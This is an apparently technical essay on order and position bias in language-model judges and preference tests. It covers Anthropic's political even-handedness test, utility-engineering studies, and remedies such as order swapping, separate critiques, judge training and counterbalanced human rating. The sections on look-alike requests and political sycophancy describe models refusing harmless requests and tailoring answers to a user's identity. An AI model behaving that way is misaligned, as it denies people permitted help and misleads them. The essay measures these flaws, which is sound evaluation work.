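Anthropic's November 2025 test uses nine task types on each of its 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees both responses when it judges even-handedness, and Anthropic doesn't describe swapping their order. Order can't affect the scores for refusals and hedging, because the grader scores those one response at a time.

Anthropic reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic seems right to treat the four highest scores as similar. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the 3-point difference between Gemini and Sonnet would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. But nine pairs share each topic. If those nine always had the same result, the test would in effect contain only 150 pairs, and the standard error would be about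 2.4 points. Under either assumption, Llama 4's score is too low to be due to chance.

The 66% is harder to interpret because the test doesn't measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. A grader would probably also find some differences between two of Llama 4's responses to one prompt. A model whose essays vary a lot in quality will fail more pairs than a more consistent one, even if it treats both sides alike. Anthropic warns that results may fluctuate between runs by more than the reported margins of error. The score also counts only the pairs that the grader called similarly helpful, so a low score doesn't show which side received the better responses.

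Position bias may affect the result less here than in an ordinary comparison. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.25 to "A is better", 0.15 to "B is better" and 0.60 to "similarly helpful". If swapping the responses only exchanges the first two numbers, the pair passes in both orders. Position matters when it lowers the probability of "similarly helpful", and only a swap test would show whether that happens. "Similarly helpful" is also always the last option, which could be another problem, since a grader that favors the last option would raise every model's score.

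The graders also disagreed about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by GPT-5 on 250 prompts, where the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude failed, in which one response merely noted that the issue was complex or one side received clearly stronger arguments. Both graders saw both responses, so showing a grader the pair doesn't guarantee that it will count a difference between the responses.

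The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but they would often have agreed by chance because they called most pairs even-handed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. This implies that two graders who chose each option as often as these two did, but ignored the responses, would have agreed about 82% of the time.

Other researchers reused the prompts in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). They trained and tested models with five random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the training targets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses. The researchers treat their results as directional because a grader may favor the style of a related model.

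A model can also be even-handed in Anthropic's test and still have a political slant when nobody asks it to take a side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines neutrality by how far people with opposing views approve of the same response. In 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people on 20 issues, the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Anthropic's test mostly measures whether a model argues equally well for both sides on request, so the two results don't contradict each other. Stray's participants averaged 28 evaluations each, so earlier responses could have influenced later ratings.

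### Names, identities and tone

The same design can test whether a model adapts its answers to the person asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that varies the user's identity and stated opinion. Several model judges each receive a political dilemma, a description of a related event and one response, and the test uses their majority verdict. Because the judges don't compare responses, the test doesn't need to swap the order of responses.

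To make up for the missing comparison, the judges mark whether each response treats one position as the only defensible one, uses loaded contrasts, leaves out one side's facts, or makes moral claims that go beyond the evidence. The description of the event helps because a judge that sees only one response can't notice an omission without knowing what the response could have included. But the marks are yes-or-no, so if the response to one user leaves out a minor fact and the response to another leaves out every fact on one side, both get the same mark.

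In hiring tests, the model under test often sees both candidates and picks one, so their order can affect its choice. Yin and colleagues compared résumés in both orders and found that, at temperature 0, the order of the candidates affected all three models' choices more than their gender did.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the two ways of grading. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. This gave 600 pairs, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared the letters in each pair on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer" one to "strongly prefer" the other. They also rated each letter alone for how likely they were to select the candidate.

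Side-by-side ratings of the letters varied more and were more often extreme than the differences between separate ratings, which clustered near zero. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods on three of the six dimensions. Side-by-side rating may have exaggerated the differences between letters, or separate rating may have been too coarse to show them. Khan and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the letters in this test, so position bias may account for some of the extreme ratings.

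On long-term versus short-term orientation, asking the model for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.05 for the choice between joint and separate rating. A researcher could easily report a cultural preference that depends on whether the model had to explain itself.

The letters also show how hard it is to change only one feature. Rewriting a letter in a more restrained tone may make it clearer or duller, and the model may be responding to that difference. Swapping a name is a much cleaner change because the rest of the text can stay identical.

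### Requests that look alike but deserve different answers

In the tests so far, the evaluator hopes that the changed feature makes no difference, but with look-alike requests, it should change the response. For example, a careful model should answer "How do I kill the ivy on my wall?" but decline "How do I kill my neighbor's ivy without getting caught?", even though the wording is similar.

If a test uses only harmful requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The evaluator therefore needs to pair each harmful request with a near-identical harmless one, and can count how often the model refuses the first and answers the second. A model that always refuses then scores zero. If the runs are independent, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones gets both right about 90% of the time, and a model that refuses 60% of each kind gets both right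 24% of the time.

The correct answer is known in advance, so the grader has little reason to see the two responses together. Grading them separately avoids position bias and keeps a full answer to one request from making a cautious answer to the other look like a refusal. The grader does need to see the request that each response answers, because general advice about ivy might be a complete answer to the harmless question and a safe partial answer to the harmful one.

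Evaluators still need to run each prompt more than once. If a model refuses the harmless request in 6 of 20 runs, a single run would miss the problem 70% of the time.

### When the model itself chooses

Some tests measure which of two things a model prefers, so there is no response to grade. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B".

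They asked each question in both orders, in most experiments ten times per order at temperature 1, and combined the answers. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that rank the outcomes, which would predict the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and Φ turns the result into a probability. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half of the choices when both orders are combined, and the formula assigns them equal average utilities. It does the same for a model that chooses at random.

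Without this balancing, an order effect can be mistaken for an opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives an example from the Political Compass test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. A model that always picks the first answer, "Strongly Disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 toward the authoritarian end of the social one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features such as a view. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so a price calculated from its answers would be meaningless. Llama 3.3 70B had a smaller order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

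GPT-4o showed an order effect in some of Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons. Offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to use "B" in the same way.

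Critics see the pattern as evidence that the preferences are weak and that position can easily override them. On that view, the model may have no stable preference to measure in such cases, and averaging its answers over the two orders only makes them look consistent.

The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices depend on more than position, but weaker evidence of indifference. Suppose the model also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would value the two sums equally, because each would be worth the same to it as the car. A preference too weak to overcome the position effect would explain these answers more easily. The model's comparison of money with cars may also be too rough to register a difference of $1,500.

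An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by raising the sum in small steps at temperature 1. If the model picks the money a little more often with each step, it has a preference that its fixed answers did not show. If its choices don't change until the sum reaches, say, $6,000, its comparison is rough. Mazeika and colleagues report only three amounts.

The other evidence is that averaging over the two orders made the utilities much better at predicting choices not used to fit them. But the formula has no term for order, so any position effect makes its predictions worse, and averaging removes that effect whatever its cause. The improvement would therefore appear whether the model was indifferent or had a fragile preference.

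*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six model judges on pairs of responses, shown in both orders, and let them decline to name a winner. Some pairs were known ties, because equal numbers of criteria favored each response. Four judges occasionally picked a winner in these pairs anyway, always the response labeled A, as Mazeika and colleagues' explanation predicts.

Mistral-Small-24B, by contrast, never picked a winner in a tie. When more criteria favored one response, it sometimes picked that response, 119 times in the original order and 129 times after the swap, but only when the response appeared as A, so no pair produced the same winner in both orders. Its preference showed up only when position supported it, and averaging would have recorded a weak preference instead of indifference. These results show that an order-dependent choice can contain information about what the model favors,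 although they come from judgements against criteria and don't prove that models choose between cars and money in the same way.

The distinction matters most for exchange rates between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues infer from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate depends on the point where two outcomes are equally attractive. If the order of the options decides the answer over a wide range of quantities, the choices combined across both orders are 50–50 throughout that range, and the exact rate comes largely from the curve the researchers fit to the other choices.

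### Letting the model say that it has no preference

One way to test for indifference is to offer it as an answer. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favored some countries over others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so in 100% of comparisons.

Khan and colleagues argue that the forced choice created much of the apparent ranking. Their result shows that forced choices aren't enough to establish a ranking, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o is indifferent. Developers train models to give socially acceptable answers, and "No preference" is the obvious one when the question is whose life is worth more. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A useful control would offer "No preference"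 in a case where a preference is almost certain, such as $10,000 against $1,000, and in a case where the forced choices are consistent but the preference is embarrassing.

Models also differ greatly in how often they give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked what they preferred, and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A model that answers "Depends" may have a firm preference once given the details, so counting it as indifferent would be a mistake.

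The evidence for some underlying order is nevertheless strong. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The study also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so consistent answers don't necessarily predict what a model will do.

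High accuracy can also hide inconsistency in close comparisons, because many of the predicted choices may be easy. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test for this inconsistency in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and its choices come from a single ranking with random noise, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. They checked this condition for seven open-weight models on four tasks: comparing city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas.

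All the models broke the condition more often than chance could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues looked only at choices with the same wording and order. So order effects can't be the whole reason for unstable preferences. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

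Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses different ones in different runs. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. If so, a 50–50 result could mean either that the model is indifferent or that it uses two rankings with firm, opposite preferences equally often.

The mixture doesn't explain every violation of the condition. Gemma 3 12B also violated it, yet the best fit on three of the four tasks was effectively a single ranking. The model may weigh different features in different comparisons, such as age for one pair and occupation for another, and neither adding a neutral option nor changing the order would reveal that.

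## Procedures that reduce order effects

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the pair, and the choice of rule can change the result.

### Judging in both orders

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 prompts. It picks A in both orders on 36 prompts, B in both orders on 24, and whichever response came first on the other 40.

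| How the evaluator scores the pairs | A's win rate | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One run, A always first | 76% | Order has no effect |
| One run, A always second | 36% | Order has no effect |
| Both orders, each flip counts as half a win | 56% | A and B are equally good on the flipped pairs as a group |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 60% | A would win the flipped pairs as often as it won the others |

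If the judge weakly prefers one response in each of the 40 pairs where its verdict flipped, A's true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. Two verdicts per pair aren't enough to narrow that range.

Evaluators commonly count a flip as a tie, or half a win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does it with GPT-5.1 as the judge. A tie is usually the safer assumption, because flips come mostly from close pairs. Dropping the flips leaves mostly pairs with larger quality gaps, so A's lead over B grows from 12 points to 20.

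The two rules always agree on which of two systems is ahead, since A scores above 50% under both only if it has more stable wins than losses. They can disagree on how to rank two systems that are each compared with a fixed baseline. Suppose A's opponent is that baseline, and system C has 57 stable wins, 41 stable losses and 2 flips against it. C beats A by 58% to 56% if flips count as half, but A beats C by 60% to 58.2% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping flips therefore favors a system with many close pairs. A's lead over the baseline is also less certain than either percentage suggests, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 about 15% of the time.

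When the better response in each pair is already known, the evaluator can use a stricter rule and count a pair as correct only if the judge picks that response in both orders. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train judges, uses this rule on two of its benchmarks. A judge that always picks the first response gets 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% under this rule, and one that picks at random gets 25% under it.

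### Random order and repeated runs

An evaluator who can run each pair only once can choose the order at random. In the example, A's expected score is again 56%, but the result depends on how many of the 40 order-dependent pairs show A first. That alone gives the score a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Putting A first on exactly 50 randomly chosen pairs reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 points without adding runs.

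Random order can give a more precise estimate from a fixed number of calls. With 200 calls, an evaluator could judge 100 prompts in both orders or 200 prompts in one random order each. If the proportions stay the same and the prompts are a sample from a larger set, the standard error of A's win rate is 3.8 points with both orders and 3.5 with random order. The evaluator could still detect the average bias with random order, because the response shown first would win about 70% of the time, but couldn't tell which pairs would get a different verdict if the order were reversed.

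Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of chance. Yagubyan drew random subsets from the 50 runs of each comparison and checked how often the subset's majority verdict matched that of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took about 11.

The average doesn't show how much the questions differ. If every question had the same 13.6% rate of minority verdicts, a majority of three runs would match about 95% of the time. Three runs were enough for the 14 steadiest of the 29 questions, but the other 15 needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough to reach 95%. Comparisons of near-identical responses will mostly behave like those 15 questions. If a judge picks one response 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 runs to find that preference with 95% probability.

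Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs at temperature 0 in random order, but the figure of 11 comes from runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most repeats at temperature 0 would therefore add little once the judge has seen both orders. At temperature 1, the evaluator should divide the runs equally between the two orders. This analysis uses the judge's own majority verdict as its target, and that verdict may be wrong.

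### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Adding a sentence that tells the judge to disregard position takes almost no effort, and many prompts already have one. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes an experiment with five prompts that word this instruction differently. One tells the judge to "mentally 'shuffle' the samples", and another tells it to build a case for both samples before deciding. Eleven models compared all 190 pairs of 20 short writing samples in both orders. Some models were run both with and without a reasoning step, making 15 configurations.

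The verdict still flipped on 5% to 23% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. The first-shown rate ranged from 38% to 58%. The samples were written to represent 20 levels of quality, so many pairs were easy to judge. Close pairs would probably flip more often.

Every prompt in the experiment included the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped. Its wording made little difference on average. Four prompts had a mean consistency of about 89%, and the fifth, which asked the judge to look for faults, had 87%. The best prompt also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on 84% of pairs with the prompt about building a case for both samples and on 95% with another. An evaluator can reasonably keep the instruction, but still has to swap the order of the responses.

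### Analysing each response alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues developed a method called PRePair to keep the advantages of a comparison while making it harder for a superficial difference to decide the verdict. It has three steps:

1. The judge sees the first response alone and writes a short critique.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for the second response.
3. It then receives both critiques and chooses the better response.

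The table shows accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial, the set of pairs in which the worse response looks better. In the "one prompt" version, the judge also wrote a critique of each response, but could see both responses while doing so.

| Judge | Ordinary comparison | Critiques in one prompt | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
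| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Jeong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.48% with PRePair, a figure raised by weak judges with low starting scores. The average gain in accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Most of that gain came from writing the critiques separately, since writing both in one prompt gained only about 3 points. The strongest judge gained almost nothing. On the ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PRePair made no real difference for two judges and lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

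These results measure agreement with human choices, not order flips. The last step still presents two items in an order, so the evaluator should run it in both orders. PRePair triples the calls for a single pair, but an evaluator can reuse each response's critique in every comparison. Ranking 20 responses by comparing every pair takes 190 calls, and the critiques add 20.

When two responses are nearly identical, as with the bakery stories, a critique of one may never mention the line that differs. Two critiques of the same story will also differ by chance, so the final verdict could rest on differences between the critiques that don't exist in the stories. An evaluator can check for this by running PRePair on two copies of one response and counting how often the judge finds a clear winner.

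### Scored examples and clearer criteria

Another method is to show the judge an already scored example to keep its scoring consistent. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), Lail and Markham tested this on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored every response separately from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

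| Prompt | One run per response | Average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a scored example of a bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With one sentence of criteria for the task | 74.7% | 83.6% |

A scored example of a good response helped less (72.4%), and it made no difference whether the example came from the same kind of task. The examples therefore seem to make scoring more consistent in general. Averaging eight runs also does this, which may be why combining it with the examples gave no further improvement.

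Much of the gain from averaging probably came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of prompts. Breaking ties is itself useful to an evaluator with two similar responses. But the judge graded each response separately, so this experiment doesn't test order effects. It supports using scored examples only as a small aid to absolute grading when repeated runs are too expensive.

### Several judges

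Using more than one judge makes the results depend less on one model's preferences. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same response on only 22 of 29 questions, so switching from one judge to the other would have changed about a quarter of the results.

A panel of judges doesn't remove position bias if its members share it. Suppose three judges each independently pick the first of two equally good responses 70% of the time. If all three see the same order, the majority picks the first response 78% of the time, so the panel is more biased than any single judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests giving different judges different orders. That helps on average, but if each judge sees only one order, the vote on a given pair may still depend on which judge saw which order. A better approach is to show every judge both orders, or to fit an order term for each judge, as Cai and colleagues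 do.

Judges from different developers are more likely to have different biases. A full panel may be too expensive, but having a second judge recheck a small sample is affordable. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 judged its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejudged the answers to 50 queries. The two judges agreed moderately well.

### Training a judge to give consistent verdicts

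An evaluator who can train the judge may be able to reduce the bias itself. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two Llama models as judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and under their consistency reward it earned a point only if it chose correctly both times. A judge that always favored one position would therefore earn nothing, whereas it would earn a point half the time if each order were scored separately.

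On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for the smaller model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for the larger one. The training also taught the judges to reason about the responses, so not all of the gain comes from the consistency reward. A judge trained on the same data with an earlier method reached 56.6%.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed the training algorithm instead. The standard algorithm collects several verdicts on one prompt and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. Suppose response A is better and the judge always picks the first response:

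1. With A first, all four of its verdicts are correct, so none is better than average and the judge learns nothing.
2. With A second, all four are wrong, and again it learns nothing.
3. If the algorithm puts the eight verdicts into one group, the average reward is 0.5. The four correct verdicts are above it and the four wrong ones below it, so training now pushes the judge away from picking by position.

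The full algorithm adds this joint comparison to the usual comparison within each order. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on a set of reasoning benchmarks. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also found that existing judges, including those trained by reinforcement learning, became less consistent as the tasks got harder.

Both methods train on pairs with a definite winner. In the non-mathematical part of the J1 data, for example, the worse response answers a distorted version of the user's request. That is a much larger difference than one changed line, so it is uncertain how well the training carries over to near-identical responses. Neither method is available to someone who uses a closed model through an API.

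### Does it help to reason first?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends making the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict, but the evidence for this is mixed. The first two rows of the table come from Mazur's near-identical stories, and the rest are averages over the five prompts in *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*.

| Judge | Flips without reasoning | Flips with reasoning |
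|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 64.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Grok's improvement is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's change of 8.9 points is less certain, because it is a little under two standard errors with at most 193 decisive pairs in each condition, although GPT-5.1 changed in the same direction. The Claude differences are small, and reasoning may not be their cause, because the Claude models also ran at temperature 1 with reasoning and 0 without it.

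Other studies disagree in the same way. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with and without a thinking mode and concluded that thinking helps a judge disregard order and length. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in four small models that made economic choices. Asking for an explanation first raised the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias went from 0.31 toward one slot to 1.14 toward the other. Reasoning generally made the models' choices less random. That alone could make an existing bias look stronger, but it can't explain why Qwen's bias changed direction.

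*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far a judge's graded verdict moved when two responses swapped places. Leaving out the reasoning sometimes increased the average shift but always reduced the average squared shift, which gives large shifts more weight. For example, one shift of 1.0 and ten shifts of 0.1 have the same total, but their squares add up to 1.0 and 0.1 respectively. So reasoning seems to produce more of the extreme cases in which a judge is confident in both orders but contradicts itself.

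One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when there is a difference to find, such as a calculation error. When there is none, the judge may write a justification for whichever response it already favored, then base its verdict on that justification. If so, reasoning is least dependable on near-identical responses. An evaluator should test the chosen judge with and without reasoning on a sample of the actual pairs, because results for other models don't predict whether reasoning will help or hurt.

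### Human raters

With human raters, the simplest precaution is to randomize which response appears first or on the left for each rater and each pair, and to record the order. Counterbalancing is stricter because exactly half the raters see each order.

Longer sequences need more care, because a response can benefit from its place in the sequence or from the response before it. Four responses have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to balance both effects:

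- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Across four orders, each of the four responses appears once in every position and directly follows every other response once. If equal numbers of raters use each order, a general preference for the first position or a contrast with the previous response affects all four equally. Effects from responses before the previous one may remain.

To measure how often human raters change their verdicts when the order is reversed, an evaluator can show them the same pairs in reverse order days later, with other pairs in between so that they are less likely to remember their first verdicts. But raters may drop out, and their standards can change between sessions, so half of them should start with one order and half with the other.

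In a between-subject design, each person rates only one of the versions, so neither version can influence the rating of the other. This design requires many more people, because differences between strict and lenient raters no longer cancel out. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting it. If each person rates both versions and the two scores correlate at 0.6, the evaluator needs about 157 people. With separate groups, the evaluator needs about 785 in total.

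Asking raters to list reasons or take more time is a weaker remedy, as the experiments by Hodges and those with philosophers suggest.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

All of these procedures are meant to produce verdicts that don't depend on order, but such verdicts can still be wrong. For example, two judges might compare the same 100 pairs of responses. The first always picks the longer response, which is the better one in 55 pairs, so it never flips and is right 55% of the time. The second picks the better response in both orders on 63 pairs, picks the worse one in both orders on 7, and flips on 30. If each flip counts as half correct, the second judge is right 78% of the time. Choosing the judge with the lower flip rate would mean choosing the first, which is less accurate.

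Reward models score one response at a time, so they have no order effect between responses. However, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that these scores can change substantially after minor rewording, so a reward model could still prefer one of two near-identical responses for its phrasing.

To test the judge's accuracy, the evaluator needs pairs with a known answer. The evaluator can make them by copying a response and adding one clear error, such as telling the user to descale the kettle with bleach. The judge should reject the altered copy in both orders. The evaluator can also test identical copies, where neither response is better and any stable winner would be a mistake.

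### A protocol for two nearly identical model versions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small update has improved a model.

1. Before collecting data, decide how large an improvement would matter, how to score flips and ties, and how many prompts to use.
2. Draw 500 prompts from real use. Generate one response from each version, with the same settings and in separate conversations. For 200 of the prompts, generate a second response from the old version.
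3. Test the judge on 50 pairs with a known error, 50 pairs of identical copies and 50 ordinary pairs. Try it with and without reasoning, and repeat some prompts in the same order to measure chance. Choose the setting mainly by accuracy on the known errors.
4. Judge every pair in both orders, each time in a fresh context, and allow ties. Assign the response labels at random, separately from the positions, so that a preference for a label doesn't look like a preference for a slot.
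5. Judge the 200 pairs of old-version responses in the same way. If the judge finds a stable winner as often in these pairs as in the main comparison, the stable verdicts mostly reflect ordinary variation between responses.
6. Take a random sample of the flipped pairs and run each one 10 times in each order at temperature 1. If one version wins clearly more than half of these runs, the flips hide a weak preference for it.
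7. Have people judge 100 of the pairs with counterbalanced sides, including some that flipped and some with a stable winner.

The main comparison might produce these results:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New version both times | 140 |
| Old version both times | 110 |
| First response both times | 170 |
| Second response both times | 30 |
| Tie both times | 50 |

If flips and ties each count as half a win, the new version scores (140 + 125) / 500 = 53.0%, with a standard error of 1.6 points across prompts and a 95% interval from 49.9% to 56.1%. If they are dropped, it scores 56.0%, with an interval from 49.8% to 62.2%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result establishes an improvement. If the developer had run only one order, the new version would have scored 67% when always first or 39% when always second, and either result would have looked decisive.

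Reliably detecting a 3-point advantage would require a standard error of about 1 point, or roughly 1,240 prompts. The developer should set the number of prompts in advance or start again with new ones, because adding prompts until the interval excludes 50% would eventually show an advantage even if none existed.

The report on the comparison should include:

- the exact judge model, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting
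- the number of prompts and how the developer chose them
- the number of pairs in each group of verdicts, including ties in only one order, so that readers can apply a different rule
- the new version's score in each order and over both, with its interval
- the flip rate (here 200 of 450 decisive pairs, or 44%) and the first-shown rate (66%)
- how often the verdict changed when the same prompt was repeated in the same order
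- the results for known errors, identical copies and pairs of old-version responses
- the agreement with human raters, separately for stable and flipped pairs
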